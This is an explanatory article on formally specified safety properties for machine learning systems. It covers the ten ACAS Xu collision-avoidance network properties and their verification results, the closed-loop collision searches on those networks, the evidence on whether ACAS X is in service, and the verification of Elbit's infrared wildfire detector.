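# Which deployed machine learning systems have formally specified safety properties?

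## What counts as a formally specified safety property?

A formally specified safety property is a requirement on a computer system, stated in mathematics or logic precisely enough that there is a definite answer to whether the system meets it. Computer scientists have reasoned about ordinary programs this way since the late 1960s, and the aviation industry relies on the method today. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes Astrée, a tool that checks avionics programs of a few million lines for run-time errors such as arithmetic overflows and invalid memory accesses.

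Machine learning makes this harder. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on data. No programmer chose the weights individually, so a reviewer has no design to compare them with. But the trained network is still a mathematical function from numbers to numbers, so one can state a property relating its inputs to its outputs and ask whether it holds.

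### The main kinds of property

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, define a formal specification as a mathematically rigorous description of desired behaviour that an algorithm can check. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a simple case, a network $N$ that should return the larger of two numbers:

$$\forall x_1, x_2, y.\;\; N(x_1,x_2)=y \;\Rightarrow\; y=\max(x_1,x_2)$$

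This sentence is either true or false for any particular network. The same can't be said of "The network recognises dogs", because nobody has a formula for which pictures show a dog. Bollig adds that anyone with such a formula would probably not need the network.

A safety property is a specification of a certain shape: something bad never happens. If $s_t$ is the state of the system at time $t$, the formula is

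$$\forall t.\;\; \neg\,\mathrm{bad}(s_t)$$

"The drone never touches the ceiling" is a safety property of an indoor drone. If the drone violates it, a recording up to the moment of contact proves the violation. "The drone eventually lands" is not a safety property, since no finite recording can refute it, but "the drone lands within ten minutes" is. The term describes a requirement's logical form, so a formula can be a safety property and have no bearing on whether anyone gets hurt.

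The plainest formula for a network $f$ is the *input-output property*. For every input that satisfies a condition $P$, the output satisfies a condition $Q$:

$$\forall x.\;\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

A safety property for a network that reads several thermometers and sets a heating valve might require the valve to be at most 10% open whenever the room is above 25 °C. In practice, the input condition $P$ is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and the output condition $Q$ is a handful of linear inequalities.

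*Monotonicity* relates two inputs. The output must never fall as a chosen input rises:

$$\forall x_1, x_2.\;\; x_1 \preceq x_2 \Rightarrow f(x_1) \le f(x_2)$$

Here $x_1 \preceq x_2$ means that the chosen input is at least as large in $x_2$ and all the others are equal. Seshia and colleagues use loan applications as their example: if one applicant earns more than another, all else being equal, the network should not refuse the first and accept the second. Showing a violation takes two runs of the network, so a checking program must reason about both at once. VNN-LIB, the standard file format for network specifications, gained direct support for properties that compare two runs only in version 2.0, released in 2026, according to the report on an annual contest between checking programs, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and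 colleagues, 2026).

*Local robustness* concerns the surroundings of one given input $x$. Small changes to it must leave the network's answer as it was:

$$\forall x'.\;\; \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow \mathrm{class}(f(x'))=\mathrm{class}(f(x))$$

The number $\varepsilon$ defines "small". For a photograph of a stop sign, it might allow every pixel to become brighter or darker by one step out of 255. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) explain in *The CAISAR Platform* that so much research centres on robustness because it stays well defined for images and text, where it is often impractical to write down what the network should compute.

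Finally, a *closed-loop property* covers the network together with the vehicle, body or plant that it acts on, over time. For a car with automatic emergency braking, Seshia and colleagues write

$$\mathbf{G}\,[\,\text{car moving} \Rightarrow \mathrm{dist}(\text{car},\text{obstacle}) > \Delta\,]$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times" and $\Delta$ is the minimum safe distance. The formula never mentions pixels or labels. To prove it one also needs a mathematical model of the brakes, the road and the other traffic, and the proof is only as good as that model.

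### Specifying, testing, verifying and enforcing

Writing "above 25 °C, at most 10% open" specifies a property but doesn't establish whether the network satisfies it. An engineer can then do three quite different things.

One is to test the network on a sample of readings. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out, each test covers only one input in the admissible set. If 10,000 random readings produce no violation, and they resemble the readings the valve will meet in use, a standard statistical bound puts the violation rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for a heating valve, but it does not rule out violations, and the bound does not apply to conditions that the sample left out.

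Verifying means proving that the formula holds for every allowed input, including those nobody will ever test. A verifier is a program that attempts this proof.

Enforcing the rule leaves the network unchanged and adds a line of ordinary code after it. If the room is above 25 °C and the network requests a valve opening above 10%, the code sets the opening to 10%. This runtime check makes the rule hold whatever the network computes, provided that the code and the thermometer work. However, software must be able to evaluate the rule while the system runs. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, names the lack of ground truth during operation as the main limit on such monitoring. For example, a runtime check cannot detect that the camera network has missed a pedestrian unless another sensor has detected one.

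### A proof on two units

Most of the networks that verifiers handle consist of units that compute a weighted sum and then apply a simple function, very often $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Take a network with one input and two such units,

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad x\in[0,2],$$

and the property $f(x)\le 1$.

The method that needs the least computation propagates intervals through the network. As $x$ runs over $[0,2]$, the first unit yields values in $[0,2]$. The second unit receives $x-1$, which lies in $[-1,1]$, and yields values in $[0,1]$. The difference therefore lies between $0-1=-1$ and $2-0=2$. The bound $[-1,2]$ is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats the two units as if each had its own $x$. Reaching the value 2 would require $x=2$ in the first unit and $x\le 1$ in the second.

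Urban and Miné call a method sound if every property it establishes is true. Interval bounds are sound because they include every possible value, but they can also include impossible ones, so they sometimes fail to prove a true statement.

Splitting a ReLU into its two cases fixes this. It outputs zero when its input is at most zero and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. On $[0,2]$ the first unit always outputs $x$, so only the second needs splitting, at $x=1$.

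- For $0\le x\le 1$, the second unit outputs 0, so $f(x)=x\le 1$.
- For $1\le x\le 2$, the second unit outputs $x-1$, so $f(x)=x-(x-1)=1$.

The property holds on both pieces, which together cover every allowed input. The proof works because the network is a straight line within each piece, so the two occurrences of $x$ can cancel. Splitting the interval would not have been enough by itself, since plain interval arithmetic on $[1,2]$ still gives $[1,2]-[0,1]=[0,2]$. The leading verifiers use the same principle at scale. They compute bounds that track how each unit depends on the input, and they split only where those bounds are too loose.

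Checking a property of a ReLU network is difficult because each unit that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Bollig shows that this checking is always possible in principle but NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

### What a verifier's answer means

A verifier returns one of three answers. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes them as 1 (proved), −1 (counterexample found) and 0 (inconclusive).

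A counterexample is the easiest verifier result to trust, because anyone can check it by running the network on that input. If we tighten the toy property to $f(x)\le 0.9$, a verifier may return $x=1.5$, where $f(x)=1$. The contest rules that Ladner and colleagues describe rely on this kind of check. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. A verifier loses 150 points for a wrong answer, gains 10 for a right one, and gets none for no answer.

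"Proved" is the stronger answer, but it has conditions. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs in rounded floating-point arithmetic, so a case very close to the limit can come out differently in practice. Software also commonly rescales inputs before they reach the network, and a specification that omits this step may refer to different numbers from the ones the engineer intended. Alberti and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Verifiers can also have bugs, so the contest includes artificial networks with hidden counterexamples to catch any verifier that "proves" something false.

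An inconclusive answer usually means that the verifier ran out of time. It doesn't show whether the property is true, so anyone who needs a guarantee has to treat the property as unproved. The frequency of inconclusive answers depends heavily on network size. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) used networks with a single layer of ten ReLU units, on which the verifier Marabou always reaches an answer. At the other end of the size range, Ladner and colleagues report a trial of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 contest, on six image classifiers. With 1,000 seconds per task, it left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks unresolved, or about 5%. For the worst of the six networks, the share was 14%.

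### Why a robustness proof may have little to do with safety

Local robustness is a fully formal property, but it requires only that the network give the same answer on nearby inputs, not that the answer be correct. A classifier that labels every image "speed limit 50" is locally robust at every image and for every $\varepsilon$. Researchers account for this by reporting certified accuracy, which counts only the images where the network is both certified robust and correct.

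The scores show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the guarantee. Two of the six classifiers in the α,β-CROWN trial were trained to be provably robust to pixel changes of 8/255 on small photographs in ten categories. They labelled about 57% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier could certify about 35%. Two others, trained for changes of 2/255, labelled roughly 84% correctly, and the verifier could certify roughly 63%. The first two mislabelled about four in ten unaltered photographs, a high error rate that no robustness proof would reveal.

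Each proof of local robustness covers a small region around one chosen image, and the region can be tiny. One benchmark for indoor robots in the 2026 contest allows the camera to move by a hundredth of a millimetre. *Science of Safe AI* observes that the disturbances a road vehicle meets are rain, fog and altered signs. A limit on the change per pixel describes none of these disturbances well. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats a global version of robustness, which compares pairs of inputs and so does not depend on a chosen image, but this version still does not require the network's outputs to be correct.

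Seshia and colleagues argue that some misclassifications matter more than others, and that an attack on a network is of doubtful relevance as long as its effect on the surrounding system is unclear. A car can drive on safely after mistaking an oak for a beech, but perhaps not after mistaking a cyclist for a shadow. The robustness formula is the same for both errors, so satisfying it is evidence about safety only if someone also argues, for the particular system, how a wrong label could lead to a hazard.

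### Two scales for judging a real system

How formal a property is and how deployed the system is are separate questions, but people often mistake a claim about one for a claim about the other. Formality has three grades.

| Grade | What exists | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Formula checked against the network | A formula about the network, alone or in its closed loop, and an attempt to prove it | The formula holds for every allowed input, within the model used |
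| Formula enforced around the network | A written rule and a runtime check that applies it | The final output obeys the rule, though the network may not |
| Acceptance threshold | A required accuracy or error rate, tested on a sample | An estimate for inputs that resemble the sample |

A formula belongs in the top row even if the system turns out to violate it, because the system still has a formal specification. One system can appear in several rows if it has, for example, a proof for one requirement and a threshold for another.

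The other scale has four steps. Engineers build and analyse a research prototype, but nobody relies on it. In a trial, the system acts on real vehicles, patients or machinery, for a limited time or under special supervision. An approved system has clearance from a regulator or certifier but may not be in use. A system in service is used in normal operation.

Formal specification and deployment do not always go together. *Science of Safe AI* notes that health care developers traditionally show safety through clinical trials and statistical validation, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration certify the result. Meeting that kind of acceptance threshold can put a product into service without a formal specification. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the most familiar example in the verification literature, are a family of 45 with ten formally specified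 properties, but they were a research prototype. A proof about a network holds for one fixed set of weights, so it has to be redone after retraining, even though the formula stays the same.

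## What was specified for aircraft collision avoidance, and was the network ever deployed?

ACAS Xu is part of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family, the planned successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large commercial aircraft must carry. Both ACAS X and TCAS track nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, issue an instruction called an advisory, such as "climb". TCAS chooses its advisories by fixed rules, which produce many false alarms. Only 65% of pilots comply with a TCAS instruction to climb and 70% with one to descend, according to US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) figures cited by The Air Current, an aviation news service.

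ACAS X has variants for airliners (Xa), large uncrewed aircraft (Xu) and small drones (sXu). Xu can order turns as well as climbs, and the neural networks in the verification literature belong to the part of Xu that orders turns.

### From a decision model to a table

The designers of ACAS X replaced the hand-written rules with a mathematical model of an encounter, and a computer then calculated the best advisory for every situation in the model. The model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. The rewards penalise both collisions and unnecessary alerts, so the best advisory is a compromise between the two. The score of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected score of acting as well as possible from then on:

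$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Dynamic programming solves this equation for all states by working backwards from the end of the encounter. The solution is a large table with one score for every pair of state and action.

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues) describes the table for Xu's turns. Each state has seven variables: the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction $\theta$ to the intruder, its heading $\psi$ relative to one's own, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time $\tau$ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and left or right turns at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). Because sensors never measure the state exactly, the software estimates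 several possible states, weights each by its probability, and issues the advisory with the best weighted score.

The computer learns nothing from examples in this procedure. It solves an equation whose terms engineers chose.

### Why engineers tried a network

The Xu table holds 600 million scores, one for each combination of 120 million states and five advisories. It takes up over 2 GB, even after the designers thinned it to 1/180 of its original size. It may not fit on certified avionics hardware.

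Julian, Lopez and colleagues therefore trained a network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage to 2.4 MB. In many states the best and second-best advisories have almost the same score, so a tiny error can swap them. To make this less likely, the researchers penalized errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. With this penalty, in states where the table's best advisory was a turn, the network gave the same turn 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% under the ordinary penalty. Over all states, the network's top advisory differed from the table's in about 2%.

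In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had a slightly lower probability of a near mid-air collision than the table it was trained to approximate (1.27 versus 1.55 in 10,000) and issued alerts in slightly fewer encounters (53% versus 55%). This is probably because the network's output varies smoothly while the table's jumps from one grid point to the next, so the network sometimes advises a turn a little earlier. Julian, Lopez and colleagues caution that the simulated encounters were mostly near misses, so the drop in alerts might not carry over to ordinary traffic. They also tried a conventional compression method that exploits symmetries in the table. The compressed table matched the original more closely than the network did, changing the top advisory in as few as 0.34% of states, but it needed 813 MB at that accuracy.

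To make each calculation faster, a later version split the single network into 45, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU units in six layers, and together they take up less than 3 MB. Verification researchers have studied these networks ever since.

### The ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for the 45 networks. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory. Property 3 concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards one's own aircraft. With distances in feet, angles in radians, speeds in feet per second, and $y_a$ for the score of advisory $a$, it reads

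$$\left.\begin{array}{l}v_{\text{int}}\ge 960,\;\; v_{\text{own}}\ge 980\\ |\theta|\le 0.06,\;\; \psi\ge 3.10\\ \rho\in[1500,\,1800]\end{array}\right\}\;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{clear of conflict}}>\min_a y_a$$

The property requires that "clear of conflict" not be the best-scoring advisory. This is an input-output property, and the other nine properties have much the same form.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks tested | Result |
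|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" not the worst advisory | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, approaching | "Clear of conflict" not the best advisory | 42 | Proved on all |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly | "Clear of conflict" not the best advisory | 42 | Proved on all |
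| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
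| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

That makes 171 checks, with 130 proofs, 36 violations and 5 timeouts.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for the purpose, searches for an input that violates the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Each ReLU unit becomes a pair of variables for the values before and after the function. The algorithm temporarily allows pairs that don't satisfy the function and repairs them one by one. It splits the problem into the unit's active and inactive cases only after a pair has needed five repairs. This avoids most of the splitting. On property 8, for example, the splits nested 69 deep in a network with 300 units. On eight simple test queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all of them, while the best general-purpose solver answered three. The proofs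 were still slow, and property 1 alone took about 110 hours of computing. Reluplex also calculates in floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against accumulated rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

The properties vary widely in how much they cover. Property 7 covers every distance, direction and speed that its network accepts, and Reluplex could not determine whether it holds. The box in property 3 fills about one forty-millionth of the same space. It also describes a situation in which the advisory hardly matters. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 980 and 960 feet per second close the remaining 1,800 feet in less than a second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft only a few yards sideways in that time. If they are at the same altitude, they will pass dangerously close whatever the network outputs. The proof of property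 3 rules out an absurd output at the last moment, but it does not show whether earlier advisories would have kept the aircraft apart.

### What the researchers did with the violations

Property 2 applies when one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, which is faster than sound at sea level, and the intruder is at least 55,947 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at 60 feet per second or less. In these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not be ranked last. Of the 36 networks, 35 violated this property, although it looks easy to meet at such a distance.

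Katz and colleagues concluded that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after an earlier turn advisory they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far away. That explains why "clear of conflict" does not come first, but it is less obvious why it should come last. The formula also has a weakness. It places no limit on the intruder's direction, so it includes a slow aircraft dead ahead that the faster one could reach in about 50 seconds, when a turn might be sensible.

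Katz and colleagues did, however, count the counterexample to property 8 as a fault in the network, because the network's output on that input disagreed with the lookup table and simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy. They planned to correct it by retraining.

So the researchers responded to one violation by giving up the requirement and to the other by faulting the network. Property 2 was precise enough for a machine to check, but it expressed their expectation of sensible behaviour, which turned out to be wrong or at least dispensable. Reluplex cannot check whether a property is the right one to require, so they found this out only because the property failed. If all 36 networks had satisfied it, nobody would have had a reason to look at the formula again, and the table would now list it as a proved safety property.

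### Regions in which an advisory is safe

A requirement would have a firmer basis if it were derived by working out which advisories prevent a collision. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues did this for the table-based logic of ACAS X. They modelled an aircraft that moves continuously while its advisories change at intervals, and for each advisory they proved that no collision can follow from a certain region of intruder positions. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) explain this method and extend it to neural networks in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*.

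Here a collision means that the intruder enters a flat cylinder around one's own aircraft, 500 feet in radius and reaching 100 feet above and below. Suppose the advisory is to climb at $v$ or faster, and the aircraft starts with vertical speed $v_0$ and accelerates at $a$. Its altitude after $t$ seconds is

$$h(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{a}{2}t^2+v_0t & \text{until it reaches speed } v\\[2pt] vt-\dfrac{(v-v_0)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

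For example, suppose an aircraft in level flight receives the advisory "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute", or 25 feet per second. In the model, it accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, until it reaches that rate. After ten seconds it has climbed about 211 feet. An intruder in level flight that arrives at that moment is safe if it is less than 111 feet above the altitude where the climb began, because the climbing aircraft passes more than 100 feet above it.

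This first version is too strict because it assumes the aircraft follows a single advisory to the end, when in practice the system can issue a new one at regular intervals. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call an advisory "safeable" if, after the aircraft has followed it for one interval, the strongest available climb or descent would still prevent a collision. A system that issues a safeable advisory whenever one exists will always avoid an intruder that starts in a safeable position. This turns a closed-loop property into an input-output property that a verifier can check without simulating any flight, namely that the network never issues an unsafeable advisory where a safeable one exists.

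Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues checked it on VerticalCAS, a much simplified system they built that issues climb and descent advisories and loosely resembles an early prototype of Xa. VerticalCAS has nine networks of 270 ReLU units each. Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so they replaced the curved boundaries of the regions with straight segments that overestimated the unsafe area, and cut the regions into small slices. They found counterexamples in 3,957 of the 42,032 slices (9.4%). About two thirds of these involved the advisory "clear of conflict", in some cases with a collision imminent.

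The 9.4% includes every slice with even one failing point, so it is not the share of encounters that would end badly. Many failures occur where the region in which only a climb is safeable meets the region in which only a descent is safeable at a single point. To satisfy the property, the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point, and a network that approximates a table will always miss it slightly. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues concluded that the requirement was too strict and proposed checking only positions in which at least two advisories are safeable. As with property 2, the counterexamples led to a revision of the specification, but here the researchers could identify which part of it was at fault and why.

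### Collisions with the original networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether, in closed loop with the 45 Xu networks, two aircraft could start out of range of each other, follow the advisories, and still come within 500 feet at the same altitude.

They made every assumption in the system's favour. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft using the system carries out each turn exactly and immediately. Some such assumption about the intruder is necessary, because a faster aircraft whose pilot wants a collision can always cause one. But if the system fails under these conditions, bad data and slow pilots can't be the cause.

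Their method works backwards from the collision. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were closing vertically. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checked whether the networks would have issued the advisory that leads from there to the collision. If so, they went back another second. The search along a path ends in one of two ways. If no earlier state fits, the collision cannot happen. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, there is a complete path from a normal starting position to a collision.

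To keep the number of network runs finite, Bak and Tran rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the network. A proof of safety therefore applies only to the system with rounding, and it covers only positions at whole seconds. They could confirm a collision, however, by replaying its starting position on the original networks without rounding.

The search found such collisions within a minute. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the slow aircraft cannot get out of the way in time. In another, more troubling case, the intruder comes from behind, and the network turns its own aircraft, which was already moving clear, back into the intruder's path. The two aircraft would have missed each other with no collision avoidance system on board.

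Bak and Tran then looked for conditions under which they could prove safety. With rounding, they proved the system safe if one's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another collision with the original networks. Restricting the intruder to low speeds did not rule out collisions either. In one collision, which developed over 159 seconds, the intruder flew at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the end, the intruder's direction passed straight behind the aircraft, where the input jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, and the advisory flipped from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

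Random testing would have found some of these cases and almost certainly missed others. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations with random starting positions and speeds. A batch averaged 17 collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million simulations, when they were closing vertically.

Katz and colleagues proved property 3, without exception, for the same networks that lead to collisions here. The two results are consistent because property 3 concerns a single output, while a collision results from a long series of outputs. Bak and Tran's search shows that collisions are possible, but not how often they would occur in real traffic, and some of the speeds are extreme for a drone. Bak and Tran also did not run the same search on the lookup table, so the collisions may come from the policy that the networks imitate rather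 than from the compression. For example, the aircraft that turned too late might need a system with a longer range, whether the software stores its scores in a table or a network.

### Whether ACAS X is in service

The standardised version of ACAS Xu appears to use tables. A committee of RTCA, the body that writes US avionics standards, approved the Xu standard, DO-386, on 9 September 2020. RTCA published it that December as *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020), with a second volume describing the algorithms. The minutes of the approval meeting, RTCA's *Special Committee 147* (2020), mention cost files and table lookups for horizontal coordination, but never a neural network. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, also describes the logic of ACAS X as a numeric lookup table. This evidence is indirect but consistent.

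The safety case in those minutes also differs in kind from the ten properties. It rests on simulated collision risk, with each chart based on 300 million encounters, and on comparisons with older systems. Presenters told the committee that coordinating turns between two aircraft cut near collisions by 45.6% overall, although it made two of the thirteen types of encounter somewhat worse. They also described an encounter in crowded Los Angeles airspace that Xu could not resolve. Manufacturers get a test suite of about 2,600 encounters to check their own software's outputs against. In the terms of the previous section, these are acceptance thresholds and tests, and the committee approved the standard knowing that some collisions would remain.

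Sources disagree about whether any aircraft fly with ACAS X. In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* (Leeham News, May 2026), Vincent Bianco writes that commercial aircraft have used the system for years, with neural networks compressing the tables on board. He is right that regulators have approved it. The FAA issued its technical standard for Xa equipment in February 2020, the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted Xa in 2022, and Europe allowed its use in 2025. But approval of a standard only allows manufacturers to apply for certification of a unit. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a set of FAA slides from September 2023 (Maggard, 2023), lists "No certifications granted or applied" for the Xa standard. The Air Current reported in early 2026 that the FAA had not yet certified any commercial version.

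The most recent evidence also goes against Bianco. AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance*, from June 2026, notes that Xa is approved in Europe but that systems are "not yet deployed". Cam Morast, a product manager at ACSS, told AIN that he expects to see Xa on airliners between 2035 and 2040, because current rules require it only on entirely new aircraft types, though Congress may bring the date forward. ACSS appears to be the only major avionics company making ACAS X equipment, so it would likely know if Xa were already in airline cockpits. Bianco names no airline, aircraft type or certified unit.

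The uncrewed variants are not in regular service either, as far as the public record shows. Xu was tested on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014, before the compressed networks existed. The FAA released the standards for certifying Xu equipment only on 2 March 2026, according to The Air Current. Unmanned Airspace reports that the FAA also issued a standard for airborne radar within the same weeks, which includes a class of equipment designed to support Xu. ACSS is working on Xu for programmes at Northrop Grumman and Lockheed and plans to certify it in 2027. Reliable Robotics, which develops uncrewed cargo aircraft, intends to pair Xu with its own radar. The small-drone version, sXu, was still in development when Maggard spoke in 2023, and neither AIN nor The Air Current mentions an operator that uses it. Military drones can fly without FAA certificates, so certification records would not show every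 use of Xu, but no source names a military aircraft in regular service with it.

On the four-step scale, Xa is approved but not in service, and Xu has been through trials and now has a route to certification. Even when they enter service, they may not count as machine learning. The Air Current and Bianco both use the term for ACAS X, but its tables come from solving a model, not from training on data. The 45 networks were trained, but they remain a research prototype. Only Bianco says that an aircraft in service carries a neural network. As support, he cites academic work on verifying Xu, the same line of research in which Bak and Tran found that the prototype can steer an aircraft into a collision.

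## Which other airborne networks have had properties written for them?

The ACAS Xu networks take a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, and engineers could compare their outputs with a lookup table. Most other networks that companies want to put on aircraft read images or long series of sensor data and have no table of correct outputs. Researchers have still written formal properties for several of them, most recently for an infrared wildfire detector developed by the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems.

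### Elbit's wildfire detector

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), from a joint project of Elbit and the Hebrew University, describes a fire-detection system with two networks. One scans infrared images from an aircraft and cuts out suspicious patches. The other, a classifier with about 92,000 weights, receives each patch as a pair of 25-by-25-pixel images, one from the current frame and one from an earlier frame without a fire. The system raises an alarm if the classifier's score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The two properties specified for this classifier concern missed fires, which the researchers consider worse than false alarms.

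The monotonicity property says that a stronger fire must not lower the score. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the earlier and the current background image, and $t$ the pattern of brightness that a fire adds to the current one. The property that the researchers checked is

$$\forall \alpha\in[1,2].\;\; f(b_1,\,b_2+\alpha t)\;\ge\; f(b_1,\,b_2+t)$$

When a fire becomes up to twice as strong, its score must not fall below the score at its original strength. This is weaker than full monotonicity, because the score could rise from 0.6 to 0.9 and then fall to 0.7 as the fire strengthens and still satisfy the property.

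Verifiers take a range for each input rather than a formula like this. If every pixel could vary independently within its range, the proof would have to cover countless images that no fire produces. Refaeli and colleagues therefore add a layer before the classifier that takes a single number $s$ and outputs the background plus $s$ times the fire pattern. For example, if an image had two pixels with background values 10 and 12, and the fire added 3 to the second, the layer would output $(10,\;12+3s)$. As $s$ runs from 1 to 2, the second pixel rises from 15 to 18 and the first stays at 10. The verifier can then check the layer and classifier together as an ordinary network with one input. The researchers compute the score at $s=1$ beforehand, so it is a constant and the requirement becomes an input-output property.

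The blur property deals with the optics. From far away, a young fire is smaller than a pixel, and its shape in the image depends almost entirely on how the sensor smears the light. Two sensors of the same model smear it slightly differently because of manufacturing tolerances. The manufacturer supplied a function $\psi(x,y,\sigma)$ that calculates how the light spreads over 5 by 5 pixels, given the fire's position within the central pixel and the width $\sigma$ of the blur. With $I$ for the fire's intensity and $E_b$ for the step that inserts the blurred fire into background $b$, the property is

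$$\forall x,y\in[-0.5,0.5],\;\sigma\in\Sigma,\;I\in[I_0,I_1].\;\; f\big(E_b(I\cdot\psi(x,y,\sigma))\big)\ge\tau$$

Elbit keeps the ranges for $\sigma$ and $I$ confidential. The researchers used random simulation to choose the lower limit $I_0$, an intensity that the classifier detected satisfactorily.

The manufacturer's function contains operations that verifiers do not support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it and placed this network before the classifier. The combined network has four inputs. On validation data, the imitation's errors stayed below the sensor's noise. A proof covers every blur that the imitation can produce, but how well those blurs match the real sensor has only been tested on a sample. The researchers plan to verify the imitation as well.

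They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN once per property for each background image, with a limit of four hours for each blur query.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timeouts | Average time per proof | Average time per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 1,134 | 877 | 0 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Blur | 548 | 212 | 1,251 | 2 hours 14 minutes | 44 seconds |

Refaeli and colleagues report 1,698 blur queries in one passage and 2,011 in another. The outcomes add up to 2,011.

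The monotonicity property failed on 44% of the samples, but any drop in the score counts as a failure, however small. A fire that scores slightly lower when it grows may still be far above the alarm threshold, so the 877 counterexamples do not measure how many fires the system would miss. The blur counterexamples are more serious because in each one, a fire that simulation had suggested was intense enough to detect scores too low to raise an alarm. The verifier found such counterexamples on 28% of the 760 backgrounds for which it reached an answer.

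The property may well be true on many of the 1,251 backgrounds where the query timed out, since counterexamples usually turned up within a minute and proofs took hours. The timed-out queries alone used about 5,000 hours of GPU time, and Refaeli and colleagues note that real industrial networks are often larger than this one.

Each proof also applies to only one background image, against which it covers all fire strengths or all blurs. The guarantee is therefore exhaustive in one to four dimensions, but the landscape, which varies most in use, is only sampled. The counterexamples may have been more useful to Elbit than the proofs, because its engineers trace them to particular background textures and retrain the network on similar cases.

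It is unclear whether the detector is in service. Refaeli and colleagues write that the networks are "already integrated and deployed within the practical, operational system", but they also write that Elbit is considering the system for use on aerial vehicles and that doubts about its reliability could delay or prevent deployment. Perhaps the networks run inside a complete system that Elbit has built but nobody yet relies on to find fires. The background images come from flight recordings, so the sensor has flown, but that doesn't show that anyone has acted on the alarms. Without a named operator or aircraft, the evidence shows at most that the system has been tried out.

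### Bearing wear and the European regulator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace used a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last as the example in their joint project ForMuLA, short for "Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance". According to EASA's summary of the April 2023 project report, the estimate is used for maintenance on the ground. The network doesn't steer an aircraft, but a wrong estimate could lead to a late or unnecessary repair.

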